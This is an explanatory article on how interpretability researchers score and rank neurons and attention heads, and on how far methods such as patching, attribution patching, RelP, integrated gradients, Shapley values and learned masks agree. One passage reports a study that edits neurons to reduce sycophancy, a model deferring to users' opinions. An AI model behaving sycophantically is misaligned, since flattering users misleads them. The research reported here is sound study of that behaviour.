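# The faithfulness of component rankings in neural network interpretability

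## What a component ranking claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. The small reasoning model in Mishra's *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) has 250,880 neurons, too many to study one at a time. Researchers therefore score every part for its importance to some behaviour, sort the parts by score, and look closely at the few with the highest scores (and sometimes the few with the lowest). The sorted list is a component ranking, and researchers use it to draw conclusions about a layer or the whole model.

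A ranking is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this literature and distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches human intuition, because an explanation can have either one without the other.

### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes most of what follows as addition. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. The running total at a token's position is called the *residual stream*.

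A layer adds to it in two ways. Its *attention heads* bring in information from earlier positions, so that the vector at the end of a sentence can come to reflect a name near the beginning. Its *MLP block* (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. In its plain form the block multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every resulting number through a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to turn these numbers into an addition to the residual stream. A *neuron* is one of the numbers in the middle, after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix. Each neuron has a fixed output vector $w_i$. The block multiplies that vector by the neuron's current value, its activation $n_i$, and adds up the products:

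$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i n_i(x)\,w_i$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into *logits*, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are sums too, apart from a rescaling step just before this matrix, so one can calculate how much each head and each neuron adds to any token's logit. A *component* is any part of the network that one can score and intervene on, whether a neuron, a head or a whole MLP block.

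Ranking components for a behaviour requires a number that measures the behaviour. The usual choice is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a much-studied early example, used this measure on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. The model was given unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was 3.56 higher on average. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

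### Interventions and their effects

A score can come from reading off what a component adds to the logits, or from changing the component's output and measuring the effect on the logit difference. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so an *ablation*, the removal of a component, has to replace that output with some other value.

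- *Zero ablation* puts in zeros. A head that copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence now adds nothing at all.
- *Mean ablation* puts in the component's average output over a set of texts. Wang and colleagues averaged over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a name comes next and removes the information about which name.
- *Resample ablation* puts in the component's output on another input. The head's output on a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie goes into the run on Mary and John.
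- *Patching* is the general operation of inserting an activation from a chosen second input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, one saves an MLP output from "The Louvre is in", inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris".

Wang and colleagues preferred the mean to zero because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the average as a kind of constant. Choosing one over the other can change a result considerably.

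Interventions also have two kinds of effect. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when every other component keeps its original value. The *total effect* is the change when the model recomputes everything after the intervention. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that continue ordered sequences such as the days of the week, measured the direct effect by swapping a head's output only at the end of the model, where no other component could react to it. In the Mary-and-John task, the two effects differ for some heads in GPT-2 small. These heads mark "John" as a repeated name at the position of the second "John". They add nothing at the position where the model predicts the next word, so their direct effect on the answer is zero, but they still have a total effect because later heads depend on that mark.

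The two measures can rank the components of the same model quite differently, even when both are calculated correctly. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both for every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model and found a low correlation except in the late layers, largely because other layers compensated for the ablated one (*self-repair*).

### From scores to conclusions

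The standard procedure is to choose a behaviour, score the components, sort them, inspect the extremes and draw a conclusion. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma et al., 2026) describes a version of this procedure in earlier searches for neurons tied to factual knowledge, social bias, and particular languages and cultures. Researchers computed a score for each neuron, took the top *k*, and intervened on them to check for an effect. The top *k* components are the *selected set*, and the rest are its *complement*. Researchers who think a selected set carries out a task often call it a *circuit*.

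Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the last steps in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and their scoring method returned 257 neurons. They then chose 23 by hand that had particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the label. This is decent evidence about the 23 neurons but no evidence about the other 234, which also had high scores and may do something harder to describe.

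Someone who draws a conclusion from a ranking may be making any of four claims:

- The order is right: a component with a higher score really contributes more to the behaviour than one with a lower score.
- The selected set matters: ablating it damages the behaviour.
- The selected set is enough: the behaviour survives when one ablates the complement.
- The selected set is typical: what is true of it is true of the layer.

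It is easy to infer one of these claims from another without justification, especially "enough" from "matters", or "typical" from either. A made-up layer of six neurons shows how they differ. Suppose the task is again to choose between Mary and John, the six neurons supply the whole logit difference of 4.0, their contributions add, and an ablated neuron contributes zero. Here are two such layers, with the neurons in their true order and the top two as the selected set.

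| | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | n5 | n6 | All six | Without top two | Only top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | +3.0 | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Layer B | +1.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Removing the top two neurons in layer A eliminates the logit difference, and those two alone produce all of it, so they are both necessary and sufficient. But they are not typical of the layer. Both raise the logit difference, so a reader who saw only those two might conclude that neurons in this layer favour "Mary", although n5 and n6 favour "John". The contributions of the other neurons sum to zero because they cancel out, not because each neuron has no effect.

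Layer B shows the reverse. Every neuron pushes the output towards "Mary", so the top two are typical in that respect. They also matter, since removing them cuts the logit difference by more than half, but they are not sufficient, since on their own they produce only 55% of it. These conclusions also depend on the measure. If the test is only whether "Mary" still beats "John", the top two are sufficient but not necessary, because the logit difference without them is still 1.8, which makes "Mary" about six times as probable as "John".

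Suppose a poor scoring method puts n2 above n1 in layer A and shuffles the other four neurons. The order is wrong, but the method still selects the same pair, so ablating that pair gives the same result as before. A successful ablation of a selected set is therefore no evidence for the order inside it. A correct order also doesn't show that the top components matter, since even components that have nothing to do with the task can be ranked. Suppose a layer's contributions run from +0.03 down to −0.02 and the rest of the model supplies nearly all of the 4.0. A method could sort that layer's six neurons perfectly, and the top two would still not matter.

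In real models, unlike in the table, effects often don't add, so a group of components can be necessary even if each one scores low on its own. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time, performance stayed good for every block except the first. When they ablated all the blocks after the first together, the model could no longer do the task.

### What experiments on real models support

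Onami and colleagues tested whether the selected set matters by zeroing the top 0.5% of neurons in seven open models, counting units in attention layers as neurons. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 80.1% to 0.8%, while zeroing equally many random neurons left it at 74.9%. The effect is large and the control is sensible, but the result does not show whether the 0.5% could do any mathematics on their own.

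To show that a set of components is enough to produce a behavior, one has to keep that set and ablate the rest. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". Keeping about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and fixing the other MLP neurons at their average values preserved almost all of the logit difference.

The order is harder to establish. Mishra scored single neurons on two separate halves of the data and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was 0.059, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For groups of 100 neurons, it was 0.781. Even a stable order depends on the measure used to rank the components. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), which studies a small transformer that sorts elliptic curves into two classes, ranks the 512 neurons of an MLP block twice, once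 by how well a neuron's activation separates the classes and once by the size of its weight on the output. None of the ten neurons with the largest output weights ranked in the top 100 for separating the classes.

The question researchers most easily leave untested is whether a selected set is typical. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, which looked mainly at image classifiers and earlier generations of text models, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that studies of single neurons encourage researchers to assume that a picture of what excites a neuron represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly bounded part of the task, and that its behaviour "is representative of the network's behavior". One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", which researchers found in 2017 in a network trained to predict text. Its activation tracked whether a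 text was positive or negative, and it became a popular illustration. Two years later, another group found that ablating it had minimal impact on the network's ability to detect sentiment.

Another case concerns class selectivity, the degree to which a neuron responds differently to different classes of input. Selective neurons are easy to find and describe. However, when Leavitt and Morcos had trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, the networks did not need it to perform well, and some performed better without it. They also cite contrary evidence from language tasks, where ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. They object to drawing conclusions about a network from a striking neuron without verifying them. Among other remedies, they propose that anyone who shows an example also show where it lies in the distribution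 of the quantity of interest. For a ranking, that means printing the whole layer's scores beside the few neurons shown.

### Pruning and editing by rank

Rankings are used to prune models as well as to explain them. Pruning deletes low-ranked parts to make a model smaller and cheaper to run. Mishra ranked attention heads by how much the model's prediction of certain tokens worsened when he ablated each head. A reasoning model has usually stated its answer in its written reasoning before it gives the final answer, so the final-answer tokens are trivially easy to predict, and ablating almost any head makes little difference to them. Pruning by a ranking based on these tokens, instead of one based on the reasoning tokens, lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points in one 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 40 of 336 heads removed, and by 32.2 points in another, with 44 of 336 removed. In two 7-billion-parameter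 models, the results were too noisy to show which ranking was better.

Model editing changes selected weights to change a behaviour. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's habit of deferring to the user's opinion. They trained a simple classifier to recognise sycophantic answers from the model's activations, used the classifier's weights to rank neurons, and retrained only the top 3% or so. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from about 90% to 50% on both philosophy and language technology questions, but rose from 50% to 80% on political questions. None of their four baselines retrained a random 3% of neurons, so it is hard to say how much of the change is due to the ranking.

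Evidence had already cast doubt on the assumption behind such work, that the place where a method locates a behaviour is the place to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used patching to locate 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, then tried to overwrite them at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the patching result for each fact raised that only to 94.8%. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results for two newer models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. When layers rather than individual facts were compared, location and editing success correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream. In Dream, three methods of locating the facts agreed closely, but editing worked well over a much broader range of layers than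 the ones they picked out.

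## How components are scored

Scoring methods differ most in how many times they run the model. A *forward pass* is an ordinary run from text to logits. A *backward pass* goes through the same computation in reverse and yields a *gradient* for every component at once, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes as that component's activation changes slightly. The number of runs matters because there are so many components to score. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron separately at each token position, which gives 2.7 billion items for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

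| Method | Model runs to score *n* components on one pair of inputs |
|---|---|
| Weight norm | none |
| Activation size, direct logit attribution | 1 forward |
| Attribution patching, relevance patching, interaction-aware backpropagation | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | usually about 10 forward and backward |
| AtP\* | up to 4 forward, 1 backward, and 1 more backward per layer |
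| Learned masks | thousands of forward and backward, spread over many pairs |
| Single-component ablation or patching | about *n* forward |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ forward |

Scores also differ in whether they keep their sign. A signed ranking puts components that work against the behaviour at the bottom, while a ranking by absolute value puts them at the top and components with almost no effect at the bottom. "The lowest-scoring neurons" can therefore mean two different groups. The sign also matters when averaging effects over prompts. A neuron that adds 2 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has a mean effect of 0 and a mean absolute effect of 2. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging their estimates so that opposite effects don't cancel.

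### Scores from a single run

The scores that take the least compute are the size of a neuron's activation, $|n_i|$, the length of its output vector, $\lVert w_i\rVert$, and the product of the two, which is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. None of them depends on the answer under study. A neuron can add a very long vector that raises the logit of "the" without changing the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John".

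*Direct logit attribution* does depend on the answer. Because the logits are a sum, one can multiply each neuron's addition by the part of the final matrix that produces the two logits in question:

$$s_i=\frac{n_i(x)\;w_i\cdot(u_{\text{Mary}}-u_{\text{John}})}{\sigma(x)}$$

Here $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the final matrix's vectors for the two names, and $\sigma(x)$ is the rescaling factor just before that matrix, taken from the same run. For an attention head, the head's whole output replaces $n_i w_i$.

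Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared both kinds of score on questions with one-word answers, such as capitals and colours. For each question, they picked the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons, set their weights to zero, and measured the probability of the right answer.

| Score used to pick ten neurons | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
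| (no neurons removed) | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Length of output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation size | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Activation size × length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| Log probability of the answer from the neuron alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in log probability when the neuron is added | 3.4% | 9.2% |

Removing the most active neurons made the right answer slightly *more* likely, presumably because many of them promoted other words. The last two scores are related to direct logit attribution, and removing ten neurons selected by either one roughly halved the right answer's probability. The models are old, but the reason for the difference applies to other models too.

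The score in the last row also avoids a flaw in scores based on one token's logit. Adding (3, 1, 1, 1) or (6, 4, 4, 4) to the logits of a four-word vocabulary gives the same probabilities, although the second addition raises the first word's logit twice as much. Yu and Ananiadou therefore compare the answer's probability with and without the neuron's vector in the residual stream. The difference between two words' logits also avoids this problem, because raising both logits equally leaves it unchanged.

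All these scores measure only direct effects, so they give zero to the heads in GPT-2 small that mark "John" as a repeated name. They can also overstate a component's effect, because a later component can cancel what it added. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports total effects on 1,024 prompts for the 45 components of Chinchilla with the highest direct effects on multiple-choice questions. One head among them had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect on some prompts, so the zero median was not enough reason to remove it from the list.

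### Changing one component at a time

Ablation and patching, with everything after the component recomputed, give the total effect. Write $m(x)$ for the logit difference on the original input, $a_c(x)$ for the activation of component $c$, and $x'$ for the second input. The patching score is the drop in the logit difference when the component takes its value from $x'$:

$$s_c=m(x)-m\big(x;\;a_c\leftarrow a_c(x')\big)$$

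A positive score means that the component supports the behaviour (some papers use the opposite sign). Zero and mean ablation use zero or the component's mean activation in place of $a_c(x')$. Most researchers treat this score as the reference that methods using less compute should reproduce. It needs one forward pass per component, so at a thousand passes a second, scoring the 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla would take a month for one prompt.

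Patching measures the effect of each intervention exactly, but it intervenes on only one component at a time. If two heads each supply the name "Mary" and either one is enough, patching gives both a score near zero.

### Attribution patching

*Attribution patching* replaces all those runs with a straight-line estimate. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient on the original input:

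$$\hat s_c=\big(a_c(x)-a_c(x')\big)\cdot\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\right|_{x}$$

Computing the scores takes two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for all the gradients. For zero ablation, the first factor is the activation, so the score is the activation times the gradient.

Researchers often use the estimate only to shortlist components, which they then patch one by one. Kramár and colleagues call this second step verification. In one study from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), the shortlist has 300 neurons. The final group of twelve consists of the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, so that neurons that are weak on their own can still be included. Verification exposes components with inflated scores, but it misses important components whose estimates were too low for the shortlist, because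 they are never patched.

One cause of such misses is *saturation*. Suppose a component's activation $x$ is 2 on the original input and 0 on the second, and the output depends on it as

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. Patching $x$ from 2 back to 0 therefore lowers the output by 1. But the curve is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimate is (2 − 0) × 0 = 0. Taking the gradient at the other end doesn't help much: the slope at 0 is 1, which gives an estimate of 2.

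Attention heads saturate in the same way. A head computes a *query* at the current position and a *key* at each position it can read from. The product of a query and a key is an attention score, and *softmax* turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. When one weight is 0.999, a small change in the query hardly changes it, but a query from another prompt may shift the attention to a different position. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the worst misses were queries and keys for which patching changed the attention weights a lot.

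Their repair, the first of two that make up AtP\*, is to calculate the attention step exactly and use the straight line only for what follows. With $A$ for the attention weights, the score of a query becomes

$$\hat s_q=\big(A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{patched}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial A}$$

where the patched weights combine the second input's query with the original keys. Keys get the same treatment. For all queries and keys together, the correction costs less than two forward passes.

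The other cause of misses is cancellation. A component's total effect is the sum of its direct effect and its indirect effects through later components, and these can have opposite signs. For example, a neuron with a direct effect of +5.0 and an indirect effect of −4.5 has a true total effect of 0.5. If the straight-line estimate makes the indirect effect 10% too large, at −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

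AtP\* deals with this by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time cutting the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates:

$$\hat s_c=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat s_c^{\,(\text{without layer }\ell)}\big|$$

Suppose the negative effect in the example runs through one later layer of a 36-layer model. The pass that cuts that layer gives an estimate of 5.0, the pass that cuts the neuron's own layer gives 0, and the other 34 passes give 0.05 each. The average is about 0.19, which is still too low but nearly four times the uncorrected estimate. That may be enough to put the neuron on the shortlist.

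Some evidence suggests that cancellation causes these misses. Of the three largest neuron misses that this step corrected in Pythia-12B, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have happened between indirect paths. The problem also depends heavily on the prompt, and Kramár and colleagues found that the extra backward passes helped less when they averaged over many prompts. Even with both fixes, AtP\* still missed some important components in Pythia-12B, but only a small minority of them on two simple prompt pairs.

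### Integrated gradients

A more direct cure for saturation is to take the gradient at several points between the two activations and average. This is the method of *integrated gradients*:

$$s_c=\big(a_c(x)-a_c(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\Big|_{a_c(x')+\alpha\,(a_c(x)-a_c(x'))}\,d\alpha$$

In the saturation example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the length of the path, 2, gives the correct answer of 1. In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the slope over a finite number of steps. Five steps, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, give 0.8, and 25 steps give 0.96.

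If only one neuron changes and everything else keeps its value from the original input, the exact integral always equals the effect of patching that neuron, because integrating a gradient gives the total change. But computing a separate path for each neuron would take more computation than patching it, so practical versions move many activations along the path together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes one such version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which moves the whole input from the altered text to the original. The gradient for one component then depends on the values of all the others at that point on the path, so the result is no longer the effect of patching that component alone.

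The other drawbacks are noise in deep models and the computation required. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for integrated gradients in their work on neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Relevance patching

*Relevance patching*, or RelP, gets by with one backward pass and changes what that pass computes. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining image classifiers. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient $\rho_c$:

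$$\hat s_c=\big(a_c(x)-a_c(x')\big)\cdot\rho_c$$

One way to obtain the coefficient is to take the ordinary gradient of a simplified model in which certain quantities are held constant at their values on the original input. This does not change the forward pass.

| Operation | What the forward pass computes | What the backward pass changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of the residual stream | $x$ divided by its overall size | treats the size as a constant |
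| SiLU, a common nonlinear function | $z$ times a factor $g(z)$ between 0 and 1 | treats the factor as a constant |
| Attention | a weighted sum of vectors from other positions | treats the weights as constants |
| Product of two signals | $p \times q$ | divides the gradient by two |

Freezing the sigmoid factor helps where an ordinary gradient gives the wrong size for a contribution. SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at $z=-1.28$, where its slope is zero, so activation times gradient is also zero. With the factor frozen at its value there, 0.22, the score is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is exactly the difference from SiLU's output at zero.

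The last row is the *half rule*. In Llama and many other recent models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the residual stream, and an ordinary gradient counts such a product twice. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give 12 and by 5 to give 15, and the two results are multiplied to give 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but the gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360. The half rule halves this estimate to the correct 180. Integrated gradients also give 180 here, but they take several times as much computation.

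Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 prompt pairs from the Mary-and-John task in eight models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured the Pearson correlation between its scores and real patching effects, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship. For the outputs of whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

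RelP doesn't solve saturation in general. ReLU multiplies its input by 0 or 1, and in the example above that factor is 0 at $x=2$. Freezing it leaves the score at 0, the same wrong score as the gradient. RelP also freezes attention weights, so it misses any effect that comes from changing them. For example, if a neuron's only effect is to make a later head attend to "Mary" rather than "John", RelP doesn't count it. RelP's rules also depend on the architecture, so someone has to choose them for each new kind of model.

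### Interaction-aware backpropagation

Edin and colleagues keep the frozen rescaling and the halved products, but let the gradient pass through the attention weights, with one modification. They target a case where ordinary gradients and single-component patching both fail. For example, a head might put weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions and copy values of 1, 1 and 0 from them. Suppressing the first attention score shifts its weight to the second position, which carries the same value, so the output doesn't change. Suppressing only the second has no effect either, but suppressing both changes the output.

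The formula for the gradient shows why. Let $A_j$ be the weight on position $j$, $e_j$ the attention score behind it, and $g_j$ the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_j}=A_j\sum_{k\neq j}A_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

If the positions with large weights all carry the same information, the differences $g_j-g_k$ between them are zero. The remaining terms have tiny weights $A_k$, so the sum is close to zero even if the output depends heavily on the large-weight positions together.

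The modification recomputes the softmax at a higher *temperature* during the backward pass. This divides the attention scores by a number larger than 1, which makes the weights more even. With scores of 5, 5 and 0 and the same three values, the gradient for the first score is about 0.0017 without the modification. At a temperature of 5, the third position's weight rises from 0.003 to 0.16, and the gradient rises to 0.013, nearly eight times as large.

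The method takes as little compute as attribution patching, but its scores estimate the effect of changing several interacting components at once. They differ from single patching effects partly by design, so patching can't serve as the reference for judging them. Edin and colleagues chose the temperature adjustment by experiment, based on what best approximated joint ablation. Their proof explains why the ordinary gradient vanishes but doesn't show that the adjusted gradient has the right size.

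### Shapley values

Game theory offers a principled way to divide a joint result. A component's *Shapley value* is its average contribution over all combinations of the other components being present or absent:

$$\phi_c=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{c\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{c\})-v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the full set of $n$ components, and $v(S)$ is the model's performance when only the components in $S$ are intact. The fractions weight every order of adding the components equally. If two components are interchangeable, the first one added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Single ablation would give both a score of 0.

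Scoring n components exactly takes 2ⁿ runs, one for each combination of components. Mixtral 8x7B has eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) scored all 256 experts. Scoring them exactly would take about 10⁷⁷ runs, so for all but very small models, researchers have to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

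Dixit and colleagues also used Shapley values to test whether neurons with large weights are important in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The correlation between weight norm and importance was close to zero when the network had about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, and was trained with no penalty on large weights. Training with a penalty that pushes small weights towards zero made the correlation high. The usefulness of weight norm as a score therefore depends on how the network was trained.

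A Shapley value still reduces what may be a complicated arrangement to a single number. Two components get 0.5 each if they contribute 1 together and nothing alone, but also if they are interchangeable and either one alone contributes 1. Ablating one component destroys the behaviour in the first case and changes nothing in the second.

### Learned masks

The last family of methods obtains scores by training. Each component gets a weight $\alpha_c$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes a mixture of what it computes in the current run and its value on the second input:

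$$\alpha_c\,a_c+(1-\alpha_c)\,a_c(x')$$

The model's parameters stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the components' weights to preserve the behaviour. A penalty on the sum of these weights pushes as many as possible towards zero. Because many components are partly replaced at the same time, training covers combinations that patching one component at a time does not.

In older mask methods, the strength of a penalty determines how many components are kept, so each size of selected set requires a new mask. Training is often unstable, and a finished mask is closer to a yes-or-no selection than to a ranking. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) drop the penalty and learn one ranking for all sizes at once. They estimate that covering the same range of sizes with older masks takes about 50 times as much computation.

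1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Pick a random budget *k*, any whole number from 1 to one less than the number of components, and a random pair of inputs.
3. Add the same constant to all scores and pass the results through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choose the constant so that the resulting weights add up to *k*.
4. Run the model on the original input, using these weights to mix each component's output with its value on the second input.
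5. Calculate how well the model still prefers the original answer.
6. Use a backward pass to adjust the scores so that it would do better, and return to step 2.
7. After a set number of steps (5,000 in many of the experiments), sort the components by score.

With three components scored 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget and the order stays the same, so the larger selection always includes the smaller one, like the nested dolls in the name.

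Mask training is closely related to the gradient methods. The gradient in the first training step has the same form as the attribution patching score, evaluated on the partly masked model. A single step of plain gradient descent yields, on average, a version of integrated gradients. Further training departs from both methods and puts mask training first on a public benchmark for finding circuits.

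The random budget is the method's weak point for anyone interested in the highest-ranked components. If all budgets are equally likely, only about 50 of the 5,000 training steps use a budget below 1% of the components, yet in a layer of neurons the interesting ones may all be in the top 1%. Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that drawing small budgets more often improved the small selected sets but made the large ones somewhat worse. The learned order therefore depends on which set sizes the researcher cares about and on the researcher's choice of success measure in step 5.

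### How far the methods agree

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, compared attribution patching with full patching for all 5,120 attention heads of Llama-3.1-70B, on a task of completing abstract patterns. The Pearson correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.983. The methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. But the Spearman correlation, which compares only the ranks, was 0.60. Pinier and colleagues caution that the complete rankings are not interchangeable.

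The two correlations are compatible if a few heads have large effects and most have tiny ones. Suppose each method is off by up to 0.05. Both methods will rank heads with effects of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 in the same order, but their rankings of a thousand heads with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 will be mostly error. The Pearson correlation depends mainly on the few large values, whereas the Spearman correlation gives every head's rank the same weight, so the thousand small ones dominate it.

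A good result for attention heads doesn't carry over to other components. Attribution patching did very badly on MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large. Similarly, Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that their rankings clearly differed from those of the weaker gradient methods for MLP blocks, but not for attention heads.

The most detailed comparison for single neurons is in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* by Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026). They used RelP to score the neurons of Pythia-1b for subject-verb agreement and then varied the method.

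| Comparison | Shared in the top 50 | Shared in the top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation alone against difference from a second input | 50 | 944 |
| RelP against integrated gradients | 44 | – |
| Direct against total effect | 42 | 356 |

"Direct" is a little loose here, because Yao and colleagues blocked a neuron's influence through later MLP blocks but not through later attention heads. Even so, the lists diverge quickly. The two top-50 lists have 42 neurons in common, but outside those 42, the lists of 1,024 share only 314 of their remaining 982 neurons. That is far more than chance, since two random lists of 1,024 neurons from this model would share about eight at most, but the thousand or so neurons ranked most important still differ largely between the two lists.

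Li and Subramani found much less agreement between EAP-IG and RelP across five models and six tasks. The mean Spearman correlation between the two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks was 0.36. For each method, they then selected the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half the examples. The two methods' sets had a Jaccard index (the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members across both sets) of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. Two sets of equal size with these indices would share about 37% and 28% of their members, respectively. EAP-IG sets for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the selected set more than changing the task did. Part of the reason is that EAP-IG strongly favours MLP blocks, which made up over 90% of its sets in the two Gemma models.

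Ranking depth probably explains only part of the gap between Yao and colleagues' 44 out of 50 and Li and Subramani's index of 0.16. Yao and colleagues selected 50 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, whereas Li and Subramani's top 10% extends far enough down the ranking that differences between neurons are small. Yao and colleagues also averaged the scores over 400 very similar sentences, while Li and Subramani selected neurons separately for each example. The tasks and models differ too.

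Agreement at the top is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the order, and it isn't conclusive even about the top. Two methods that use the gradient on the original input will both give a saturated component a score of zero, so both lists will omit it, even if it belongs there, and can still overlap perfectly. A comparison with real patching is more informative, provided that it also covers components with low estimates.

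Kramár and colleagues propose a way to do this without patching every component separately. They set aside the components with the highest estimates (1,024 in their examples), draw random subsets of the rest, and patch each subset as a whole. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test on these differences gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect that the estimates could have missed. A low limit would justify leaving those components out, but it would not show how to rank them. The test assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up.

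## Rankings by what a neuron encodes

Researchers can also rank neurons without looking at the model's output. They label each input with a property, such as the class of an image or the tense of a verb, record every neuron's activation on each input, and score each neuron by how closely its activation follows the label. This requires only forward passes and some arithmetic. The ranking shows where in the network information about the property can be found, but not whether the network uses it.

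### Correlational scores

*Class selectivity* compares a neuron's mean activation on the class that excites it most, $\mu_{\max}$, with its mean activation on all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

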